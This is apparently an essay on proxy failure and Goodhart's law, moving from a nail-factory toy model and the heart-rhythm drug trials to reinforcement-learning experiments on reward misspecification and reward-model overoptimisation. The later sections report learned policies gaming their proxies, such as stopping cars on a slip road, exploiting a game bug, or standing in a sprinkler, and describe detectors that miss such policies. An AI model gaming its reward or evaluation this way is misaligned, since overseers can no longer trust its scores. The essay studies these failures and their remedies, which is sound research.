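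Two studies can't establish how common such starts are, but they count against assuming that everyone takes the free improvements. They also suggest a variation on the steel example, in which the people who choose the mould gain from a higher count but not from saving steel. They shrink the nails from size 4 to size 2 while half the steel still goes to waste, and the factory now makes 20 nails worth 80 in total. Ending the waste instead would also have given 20 nails, worth 320. Both changes double the count, but shrinking the nails halves the value, while ending the waste doubles it. So even in a factory with plenty of room for free improvements, harm can begin at the first step if the optimiser has no reason to take them first.

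Whether a state is Pareto-optimal depends on which components are counted and how they are defined. One could defend the premise by counting workers' earnings as a component. The firms in Sialkot may then have been at a Pareto-optimal point, because the new cutting technology threatened those earnings. But a long enough list of components makes almost any state Pareto-optimal, because nearly every change is bad for somebody. The definitions matter too. The perfectionist factory is Pareto-optimal in number and size, but not in number and value per nail, because it could make twice as many nails at size 4 and each would be worth just as much.

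A reader raised the same difficulty in the comments on *Constructing Goodhart*, asking why anyone needed a causal network and arguing that machine learning already has a standard example. Developers minimise a model's error on its training data, although they care about its error on new data. A model with far more parameters than data points can get its training error close to zero and still do badly on new data. If the system starts close to Pareto-optimal, reducing training error at the expense of everything else will almost certainly make it worse.

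The reader was asked which objectives the system was Pareto-optimal for, since the term only makes sense with several. In a causal network, these objectives are the middle nodes. The reader answered that the competing objectives were training error and error on new data. This doesn't work because those are the proxy and the true objective, not two components of the goal. Overfitting is still a case of proxy failure, but its severity varies a good deal. Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict new data well.

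The reader also hoped that the remedies for overfitting would carry over, but the reply was that most of them are specific to overfitting and don't help with, for example, managing a company. That seems right for penalties on complicated models, but less clear for validation, which means checking a model on data kept back from training. Similarly, a factory can sell a trial batch of small nails before it changes all its moulds. Both methods measure the true objective on a sample, but a developer can do so in minutes, while a planner may have to wait for the buildings to be built.

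Another commenter's example shows that a proxy can fail badly without a network or a trade-off. The goal is e^(−x²), which is highest at x = 0, and the proxy is the first few terms of its Taylor series, which match the goal closely near 0. With the three terms 1 − x² + x⁴/2, the proxy grows without limit for large x while the goal approaches 0. A local search still reaches the right answer, x = 0, if it starts between −1 and 1, but from outside this range it moves ever further from 0. With only the first two terms, every search ends at the right answer. Manheim and Garrabrant's classification counts this failure as extremal, so the example can't show what causal structure adds.

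### How people choose a proxy

In Wentworth's account, people notice that some node in the middle of the network predicts good results, and they start to optimise it. A simulation can imitate this by generating a random network and picking the node that correlates best with the objective. David Manheim replied that he strongly agreed that random functions were a bad place to start, but that he had already simulated causal networks, using either random nodes from the middle or nodes selected for high correlation, and had not found these particularly useful either. People understand causal structure to some extent, he wrote, so they don't pick metrics at random for their correlation. Instead, they make mistakes in their causal reasoning or miss ways in which someone could intercept the metric. He added that he might be missing Wentworth's point, because he had been looking for specific things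 about how the failures appeared and had not been thinking about gradient descent.

Manheim's reply is an experienced person's judgement, which others can't check because he gave no figures. The steel example supports his point about correlation, which depends heavily on what varied in the past. If all earlier factories used moulds of size 4 and differed only in how much steel they had, the correlation between the number of nails and their total value is 1. If they all had 80 units of steel and their mould sizes were spread evenly between 2 and 8, the correlation is about 0.16. The causes and the damage from shrinking the mould to size 1 are the same in both cases.

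The first group of factories would also pass any best-of-n test, because the factory with the most nails always has the most steel and the most valuable output. The proxy fails only when a manager can change the mould. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, recommends asking whether each proposed improvement in the measure still brings a matching improvement in the target, rather than whether the two are correlated.

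A planner who understood moulds would not choose the plain count. The planner could instead count only nails of at least size 4. Each of these is worth 16, so the highest possible count is 20 nails worth 320, the most value the factory can produce. In this small world, the failure disappears once the planner knows the network. To make a competent planner fail, a simulation has to give the planner a network that differs from the real one.

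That requires two networks. The planner picks a proxy that would work in the network the planner believes in, and the optimiser then acts in the true one. The differences between them should be of the kinds that people tend to overlook. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three, to which we add examples from the factory:

- An ignored shared cause. The planner sees that factories with large canteens produce more value and takes the canteen for a cause, when both result from a large allocation of steel.
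- An ignored intermediary. The planner assumes that nails produced are nails used, but the railway loses some on the way, which adds noise.
- An ignored additional cause. The planner forgets that value also depends on strength. This is Wentworth's parallel node.

The simulation also has to specify what the optimiser can do. If it only selects among existing factories, Manheim and Garrabrant expect these mistakes to worsen regressional failures or produce extremal ones. They also list three interventions that lead to causal failures. The optimiser can set a shared cause of the metric and the goal, so any remaining relationship between them comes from other influences. They compare this to a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which scores on two different tests probably agree less than before. The optimiser can also set a node on the path from the goal to the metric, which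 makes the two independent, or set the metric itself.

Wentworth's network cannot represent false reporting, because its proxy is the actual number of nails. Real planners see a reported number. If the report is a separate node, with arrows from the actual number and from the clerk who records it, the factory can raise its score without making any nails. This is probably the kind of thing Manheim meant by intercepting a metric. The planner's own network would have to omit the arrow from the clerk, because a planner who knew the clerk could change the report would send an inspector to check it.

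*On the strength of goodhart's law*, a workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, covers part of this topic. They conclude that a system that learns on a causal structure without taking it into account ends up with a misaligned goal and proxy. They distinguish three causal structures, including the ordinary shared cause. Their learner has no information about the structure, whereas Manheim's chooser has a partly correct causal theory.

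The frequency of each mistake is the hardest input to supply. A simulation in which planners overlook a parallel node half the time will produce far more failures than one in which they overlook it one time in fifty, and neither Manheim's reply nor his paper with Garrabrant estimates the rate. An estimate would require records of proxies that competent people chose for stated causal reasons, and later measurements of the true objective. Medicine has some records of this kind, because researchers have occasionally tested a surrogate endpoint against the outcome it stood for.

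## Heart-rhythm drugs and the choice of a real proxy

In drug trials, a surrogate endpoint is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that researchers use as a proxy for the true objective, an outcome patients care about, such as survival. In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) describe drugs for irregular heartbeats as the most famous case of a treatment that improved the surrogate but worsened the outcome.

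### Why doctors trusted the proxy

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. These patients are more likely to die. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites a fourfold higher mortality rate among those with more than ten extra beats an hour.

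There was also a plausible causal explanation, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* recounts. A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. This damage causes extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is often fatal. Suppressing the extra beats should therefore prevent deaths.

The proxy was easy to measure because a portable recorder can count a patient's extra beats, but deaths are much harder to study. Veeva's registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes a pilot study that began in 1982 and compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. The pilot tested whether the drugs reduced extra beats over a year, but it was too small to show whether any of them affected mortality.

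Doctors were already using such drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) that suppressed arrhythmias effectively, for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or severely symptomatic. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States, although no follow-up trial had checked whether they reduced deaths. Echt and colleagues cite earlier studies of antiarrhythmic drugs that had failed to show a lower long-term risk of sudden death. Someone who believed that suppressing arrhythmias prevented sudden death could attribute those results to small trials or weak drugs.

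### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the causal claim directly. It enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Most therefore had less severe rhythm problems than the patients for whom the FDA had approved the drugs.

Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers gave each patient one or more of the drugs and recorded the effect. Only patients for whom a drug suppressed the extra beats entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) had entered it, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Everyone in the drug group had therefore already improved on the proxy.

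The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. The final figures for these two drugs cover an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Echt and colleagues could not explain the mechanism. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so doctors who watched for these would have had no warning.

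In this trial and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a 40% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Adjusting for other differences between the patients reduced the gap only to 34%. An easily suppressed arrhythmia may simply be a sign of a healthier heart, but a doctor who compared the two kinds of patient in ordinary practice could easily have concluded that suppression saved lives. The randomised comparison avoided this mistake because the patients in both groups had responded to a drug.

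### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* introduced the term *surrogate paradox* for cases like this, where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The following example uses invented numbers, with 1,000 patients in each row.

| Treatment | Patients with many extra beats | Patients with few extra beats | Deaths |
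|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 500, of whom 10% die | 500, of whom 2% die | 60 |
| Drug that acts only through the beats | 100, of whom 10% die | 900, of whom 2% die | 28 |
| Drug that also has a harmful side effect | 100, of whom 15% die | 900, of whom 7% die | 78 |

Both drugs have the same effect on the proxy. In every row, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die, so the proxy predicts survival under all three treatments. But suppressing extra beats lowers the average risk of death by only 3.2 percentage points, so any side effect that adds more than that would cause net harm. The side effect here adds five points to everyone's risk.

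According to the summary in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, asks researchers to consider three sources of the paradox, one of which is a harmful side effect. A side effect bypasses the proxy, as a parallel node does in the nail factory.

A proxy can also fail because it and the outcome share a cause. If scarring of the heart causes both the extra beats and the deaths, removing the beats saves nobody, and even a slight side effect makes the drug harmful overall.

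The paradox can also arise when the patients whose surrogate improves are not the ones for whom the surrogate matters. Suppose a drug stops extra beats in 60 patients whose beats were harmless and provokes them in 10 patients for whom they are fatal. Fifty fewer patients have extra beats, but ten more die. This can happen even if the drug affects survival only through extra beats and the beats and death have no common cause.

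Nobody knows which of these explains the trial's result. Fleming and DeMets warn that they can only speculate about why surrogates failed, because even in retrospect researchers don't fully understand the disease or the drugs.

### Prentice's criteria

Two years before the final report on encainide and flecainide, the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a test for any difference between treatments in the surrogate also be a valid test for a difference in the true outcome. He turns this into two main criteria:

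- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate history, the risk of the true outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

The drug that acts only through the beats meets both criteria, because 10% of patients with many beats and 2% of those with few die, with or without the drug. The drug with the side effect fails the second, because it raises these rates to 15% and 7%. Prentice also has to exclude treatments that change the surrogate in ways whose effects on the average risk exactly cancel out.

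*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a weaker set of conditions that is enough to exclude the paradox: a higher surrogate value must go with a better outcome, the treatment must not make high surrogate values less likely, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. A drug with additional benefits that bypass the surrogate would fail Prentice's second criterion but could meet these conditions.

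The main objection to Prentice's criteria is that they ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, satisfying the criteria doesn't guarantee that a treatment's effect on the surrogate causes its effect on the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is different from setting the surrogate by experiment.

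The table's numbers can illustrate this with a different causal story. Suppose the 500 patients with many extra beats have weak hearts, which cause both the beats and the higher death rate, while the beats are harmless. One drug strengthens 400 of these hearts, which stops the beats and lowers the patients' risk of death from 10% to 2%. The results are the same as in the table's second row, and Prentice's criteria hold exactly. A second drug stops the beats in the same 400 patients without strengthening their hearts. It has the same effect on the proxy, but 60 patients still die.

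The second drug would fail Prentice's criteria, since 5.6% of its patients with few extra beats die, compared with 2% on placebo. But researchers can discover this only by counting deaths, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in trials of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in trials of cholesterol drugs. This restriction protects his definition from the counterexample, but makes it less useful for judging a new drug.

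Hsiao and Parast take the objection further, arguing that it hardly matters whether such conditions hold in a completed trial, because researchers already know the outcome there. Their method estimates the risk of a paradox in a new trial that measures only the surrogate. They use several completed trials to estimate the average relationship between surrogate and outcome in each treatment group, and how much it varies from trial to trial. They then simulate many possible outcomes for the new trial and count how often the treatment does harm. They model the relationship in each trial as a Gaussian random function, as in the environments with many dimensions, but they base the amount of variation on past trials.

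### How researchers validate surrogates now

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that agencies now use to decide which treatments to fund. The framework ranks the evidence for a surrogate, from biological plausibility as the weakest kind to a correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients. The strongest kind is an association across randomised trials between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. When doctors adopted the suppression of extra beats as a surrogate, it had the two weaker kinds of evidence but not the strongest.

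One well-validated surrogate, according to Taylor and colleagues, is the rate at which the kidneys' filtering capacity changes over three years. Across 66 randomised trials, treatment effects on this rate accounted for 97% of the variation in treatment effects on serious outcomes such as kidney failure, with an uncertainty range of 82% to 100%. There is no international agreement on how strong the association must be, but the German assessment institute treats 72% as high.

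Even this evidence may not apply to a new class of drugs. Fleming and DeMets discuss an analysis of 50 trials of treatments that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Taylor and colleagues report that a form of cholesterol is a valid surrogate for statins but seems less predictive for fibrates, another class. They recommend validating a surrogate on trials with similar patients, treatments and comparisons.

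### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Technology companies run far more experiments than drug companies, so they can choose a proxy more systematically. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of a product and compares them with users of the old version. The company may want to know the new version's effect on long-term satisfaction, but that is slow and noisy to measure. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses a company's past tests to find a short-term measure that predicts long-term effects.

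Their criterion, *proxy quality*, is the correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome, across experiments. They show that

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal).

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The noise is the variance of the error in measuring the proxy effect within one experiment, and the signal is the variance of true proxy effects across experiments.

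The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment, because larger experiments have less noise. Suppose that in a small test, proxy A has r = 0.8 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, while proxy B has r = 0.4 and a ratio of 0.25. A's quality is 0.27 and B's is 0.36, so the company should use B. With a hundred times as many users, A's quality rises to 0.77 and B's only to 0.40.

The simple correlation between measured effects on the proxy and the outcome across past tests can be misleading. Each test measures both on the same users, so chance differences between groups of users can affect both. In one synthetic example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the measurement errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. By our calculation, the measured effects then have a correlation of 0.53. Tripuraneni and colleagues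 therefore fit a statistical model that separates true effects from measurement errors.

They tried the method on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. It combines three short-term measures, chosen by experts, into a weighted average and adjusts the weights to the size of each test. On tests not used to set the weights, the combined proxy had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method of combining the measures and 0.258 for the best single measure. The new proxy also agreed somewhat better with clear results on the long-term outcome.

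The improvement is modest, and a quality of 0.30 is still low. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, the paper's formula implies that about 40% of changes with a positive measured effect on the proxy have a negative long-term effect. A company that acts only on clear results would adopt such changes less often.

The method assumes that a new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though they found no significant evidence against it in their data. The assumption would become doubtful if engineers began designing changes specifically to raise the combined proxy, because the past tests would no longer be representative of the new ones.

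### What random functions leave out

The history of the heart drugs contains several things that an environment of random functions lacks:

- The people who chose the proxy had partial causal knowledge. They were right that frequent extra beats indicate danger, but wrong about what suppressing them with these drugs would do. Manheim's objection to choosing proxies by correlation alone fits this case.
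- A drug could affect survival through pathways other than the extra beats. The proxy's error could therefore differ from drug to drug, and two drugs that did equally well on the proxy could have very different effects on survival. Such side effects may explain the deaths in the trial, but the mechanism is unknown.
- Researchers could test the outcome separately, but only slowly and at great expense. Fleming and DeMets describe how the FDA's worries about a type of heart-failure drug led to a mortality trial of one of them, milrinone. It improved the heart's output and patients' ability to exercise, but 29% of patients died, compared with 23% on placebo.
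- People revised their methods after the failure, though not always correctly. The researchers continued with moricizine and, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports, tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. Moricizine also turned out to increase deaths. Flecainide received a warning for certain heart-attack patients, which *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* considers justified, but the review argues that doctors then wrongly extended the trial's result to many other heart conditions.

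An environment with these features would need a planner with an incomplete causal network, options with their own side effects, a costly test of the true objective, and a rule for what the planner does after a bad result. The trial is famous for its failure, so it isn't a reliable guide to how often any of this happens. Hsiao and Parast also describe a success. The FDA first approved the leukaemia drug imatinib on the basis of blood measurements, and later studies found that it improved survival.

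Nothing in this history also searched for weaknesses in the measure, as an optimiser would. Doctors chose among a few drugs and doses, which is closer to best-of-n with a small n than to a search through millions of options. Drug companies had a financial interest in the drugs' success, but that is different from searching for compounds that lower the count of extra beats without helping the patient. The net harm therefore occurred under light optimisation pressure. Comparing drug with placebo gives only two points on the curve, so it can't show whether a lower dose would have helped or how much worse a stronger search would have made the outcome.

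## Simulators with proxies written by people

Researchers can imitate the heart doctors' situation in a simulator. They write a proxy that a sensible designer might choose, train a program to maximise it, and check how well the program scores on the true objective, which the simulator also calculates. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine proxies this way in four simulators, when there were many anecdotes about reward hacking but few systematic results.

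In the traffic simulator, the program drives a few cars among many that follow a standard model of human driving. In the pandemic simulator, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules for a population based on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulator, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth simulator is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the program flies a plane.

### Three kinds of mistake

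Pan and colleagues sort the proxies by the kind of mistake they contain:

- Wrong weights. The proxy includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance. One traffic proxy penalises lane changes too lightly.
- A wrong stand-in concept. The proxy expresses the goal through a different quantity, such as the cars' average speed in place of the average commute time.
- Too narrow a scope. The proxy covers only part of the system. One traffic proxy measures speed only near the point where a slip road joins the motorway.

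They then increased the size of the neural networks that chose the actions by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. Larger networks generally reached higher proxy scores. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

| Simulator | Mistake in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Weights | No | No |
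| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commute time | Stand-in | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the slip road | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises illness too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Stand-in | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Undervalues smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
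| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Stand-in | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Stand-in | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to worse true outcomes, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt. With the speed proxy, small networks let their cars join the motorway, which slows the traffic there a little. Above a certain size, the networks stop their cars on the slip road. The cars already on the motorway, which far outnumber them, no longer have to brake, so the average speed rises. But the people in the stopped cars remain stuck, so the average commute becomes much longer.

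The researchers wrote only the flawed proxy, and the learning program found the behaviour that exploits it, whereas Gans placed the bad answer himself. In Riverraid, some programs found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level, which gave them a high score for surviving without shooting.

The count of five depends on how one applies optimisation pressure. The Riverraid proxy that undervalues smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues instead trained a program on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

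An abrupt change is hard to predict from smaller networks, so Pan and colleagues also tested whether software detectors could recognise a bad policy by comparing its actions with a trusted policy's. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

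### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* starts from the idea that designers imagine some ordinary range of behaviour and write a reward that works there. Among human drivers, higher average speeds do go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure the correlation over the states and actions of a reference policy, which serves as the baseline distribution. The proxy is *r-correlated* if, for some r above 0,

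average of [(proxy − mean proxy)/σ_proxy × (true − mean true)/σ_true] = r,

where the σ's are standard deviations and every average is over the reference policy's behaviour. The definition puts no limit on how far the two rewards can differ in situations that the reference policy never reaches. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation reveals almost nothing about what happens when cars do.

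The choice of reference policy can even change the sign of the correlation between a proxy and the true reward. For the speed proxy, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation, the only one in their study, while Laidlaw and colleagues report a clearly positive one in *Correlated Proxies*. Pan and colleagues compared totals over whole runs of programs in training, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared single moments under a model of human driving.

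The definition leads to a remedy through a short derivation. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can seek out situations where the remainder is large, but a standard inequality limits the remainder's average to √χ². Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each combination of state and action. Rearranging gives

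true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1−r²) × √χ²],

with both gains in standard deviations. The remedy is to maximise the proxy minus a penalty of σ_proxy √(1−r²) × √χ². A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

The usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of actions, not of visits. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin every five minutes barely changes any single action, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits detects this shift but is harder to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate it. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

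The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the traffic and glucose values in thousands. The last column shows results for a toy world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
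| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every proxy caused net harm. With the penalty on visits, training achieved about 85% of the improvement available from the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. These figures overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each row uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way.

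### Repairing the proxy

A penalty for leaving the reference policy is of limited use if that policy is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead adds a learned correction to the designer's proxy reward, a method called *preference-based reward repair*. Each round of the method trains a policy on the corrected reward, runs that policy and the reference policy, and collects a preference between two runs.

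The correction has to fit the answers, but two further terms keep it small. If the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly, the method favours leaving the rewards in both runs unchanged. If the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. This suits proxies that give too much reward to some bad behaviour, like the one that rewards standing in the sprinkler.

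Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and on a harder version of the tomato world. They compared it with five alternatives:

- the original proxy with the best penalty of the kinds that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed
- a reward learned from comparisons alone
- the same with a penalty for leaving the reference policy
- an earlier method that also learns a correction, but doesn't make a point of comparing against the reference policy
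- that earlier method with a penalty.

Each round used 361 comparisons in traffic and the tomato world, 1,521 in glucose and 6,241 in the pandemic simulator. After two rounds, the repaired proxy did much better than every alternative except in traffic, where it tied with the reward learned from comparisons alone. No alternative beat it at any point after the first round. Its policies outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. These results are averages over three training runs.

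In the tomato world, the alternative of learning a reward from comparisons alone produced a new flawed proxy. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned function rewarded the robot for entering any square with a tomato, because the better runs had always visited more of these squares. The robot then stayed on one such square.

Repair doesn't always remove the original problem either. In the glucose simulator, the true outcome eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair process. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also construct a small example in which the correction stops changing even though a better option exists. This happens because the proxy ranks every new pair correctly once the method's policy beats the reference policy.

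A formula, rather than a person, made each of these comparisons. It chose the preferred run at random, with odds that depended on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend this as standard practice and argue that paying experts for so many judgements would be too expensive. They also report tests with noisier answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also argue for comparing whole runs, because they consider total reward a more faithful model of human judgement for whole runs than for short clips. Earlier research found that people who compare short clips don't simply add up the rewards in each clip. Their choices depend more on how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which would take too much computation to calculate in these simulators. The researchers accept that using whole runs makes learning harder, since one answer has to cover hundreds of steps. In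 the glucose simulator, they ran short of memory and cut each run into three parts, so the argument doesn't fully apply there.

The defence is reasonable for a first test of a method, but it leaves out systematic errors. The simulated judge applies the true reward perfectly except for random mistakes, which more comparisons would average out. A designer who forgot political cost when writing the proxy might also forget it when comparing two simulated epidemics, and more comparisons would not correct that.

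### Preparing for the worst true reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng keep the proxy fixed and assume that the true reward could be any function with correlation r to it under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst such function. With both rewards rescaled as before, the worst case is

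r × proxy gain − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The first term alone is the result for Gaussian random functions, where the rest of the true value was independent of the proxy. Here the rest of the true value is only uncorrelated with the proxy over the baseline. The formula assumes it is as unfavourable as possible wherever the new policy goes.

Gans's three answers show how the two guarantees compare. The figures below are calculated from his numbers with r = 0.88, and all gains are in standard deviations.

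| New policy | Proxy gain | True gain guaranteed by ORPO's bound | Worst-case true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Always answer C | 1.25 | −2.39 | −2.19 | −2.19 |

C ranks highest on the proxy alone, but A ranks highest under both guarantees. The worst-case formula gives the tighter guarantee, which for C equals the actual result.

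Liu, Sun and Zheng compare their method with ORPO in the same four environments and a language-model task, using five training runs for each. They also test a version of ORPO with a better-trained second network, and this change alone reduced visits to situations the reference policy never reaches. They had to choose r, and picked the value with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Unlike ORPO's tuning, this selection doesn't require the true reward.

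Their method had the best worst-case reward, and its true reward was competitive with ORPO's. The worst-case result is partly by design, because the method maximises worst-case reward. A broader test in the traffic and pandemic simulators sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Over a wide range of correlations, the method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance.

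They also tried a variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This assumption excludes implausible worst cases, and the resulting weights show which features a policy is neglecting. But the variant performed worse when the list of features omitted one that was in the true reward, which is also the flaw in the pandemic proxy.

### How far the realism goes

The speed proxy fails in a particular situation that its designer didn't think of, unlike a blend of random rewards, whose failures have no such specific cause. The speed proxy's failure is therefore closer to the mistakes in causal reasoning that Manheim considers typical of people who choose metrics. The simulators also provide many steps over which small changes can accumulate, and unplanned routes to a high score.

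However, the researchers set out to write flawed proxies, so the five failures out of nine don't indicate how often a careful designer's proxy would fail. Later papers select more strongly for failure, since the speed proxy and the pandemic proxy without political cost, which they use, are both among the five that failed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shortened the training to save time, then checked that the proxies still failed. In the tomato world they started from random networks because they saw no reward hacking when they started from the reference policy. These choices make sense for testing a remedy, but they don't show how much the remedy reduces performance when the proxy was harmless to begin with.

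Researchers also write the true reward by hand. In the pandemic simulator, Liu, Sun and Zheng list a weight of 10 for infections and 10 for political cost, but another designer could defend different numbers. In the glucose simulator, papers disagree about which reward is the true one. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and expected cost as the true reward, because a poorer patient might want the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger networks' safer treatment cost more overall. The three later papers treat cost as the proxy and health as the goal. Optimising either measure worsens the other, so the two goals conflict, and the researcher decides which harm counts as the failure.

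Researchers developed all three remedies on nearly the same small set of tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built largely on the ORPO code and kept most of its training settings. They added some proxies that were not too generous, and their method still did best. But success on these tasks is weaker evidence than success on a simulator and proxy that someone else chose after the method was finished.

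## Language models scored by a proxy and a separate check

In the traffic and pandemic simulators, researchers could write the true reward as a formula. Nobody has a formula for how good an answer to an open question is, so experiments with language models need another way to score the true objective. One design scores it with a second learned model. Another gives the system visible tests to pass and scores the true objective with hidden ones.

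### A gold model in place of people

To find out when optimising for a reward model's score starts to do harm, an experimenter would have to ask people about the optimised answers at many levels of optimisation pressure, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. The experiment has four steps:

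1. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt.
2. The gold model, which has 6 billion parameters, scores both answers. The one with the higher score counts as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth of them for testing.
3. The experimenters train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. These are the proxies.
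4. They optimise the language model for a proxy's score, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and the gold model scores the results.

The gold model can score any number of answers cheaply, so the experimenters could trace the whole curve.

### The fitted curves

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe this downturn in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial language model. R is the gold score, set to 0 for the initial model:

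- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α is the gain per unit of distance before any losses, and β determines how quickly the losses grow. Both depend on the proxy and the method of optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. The second formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They proposed the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

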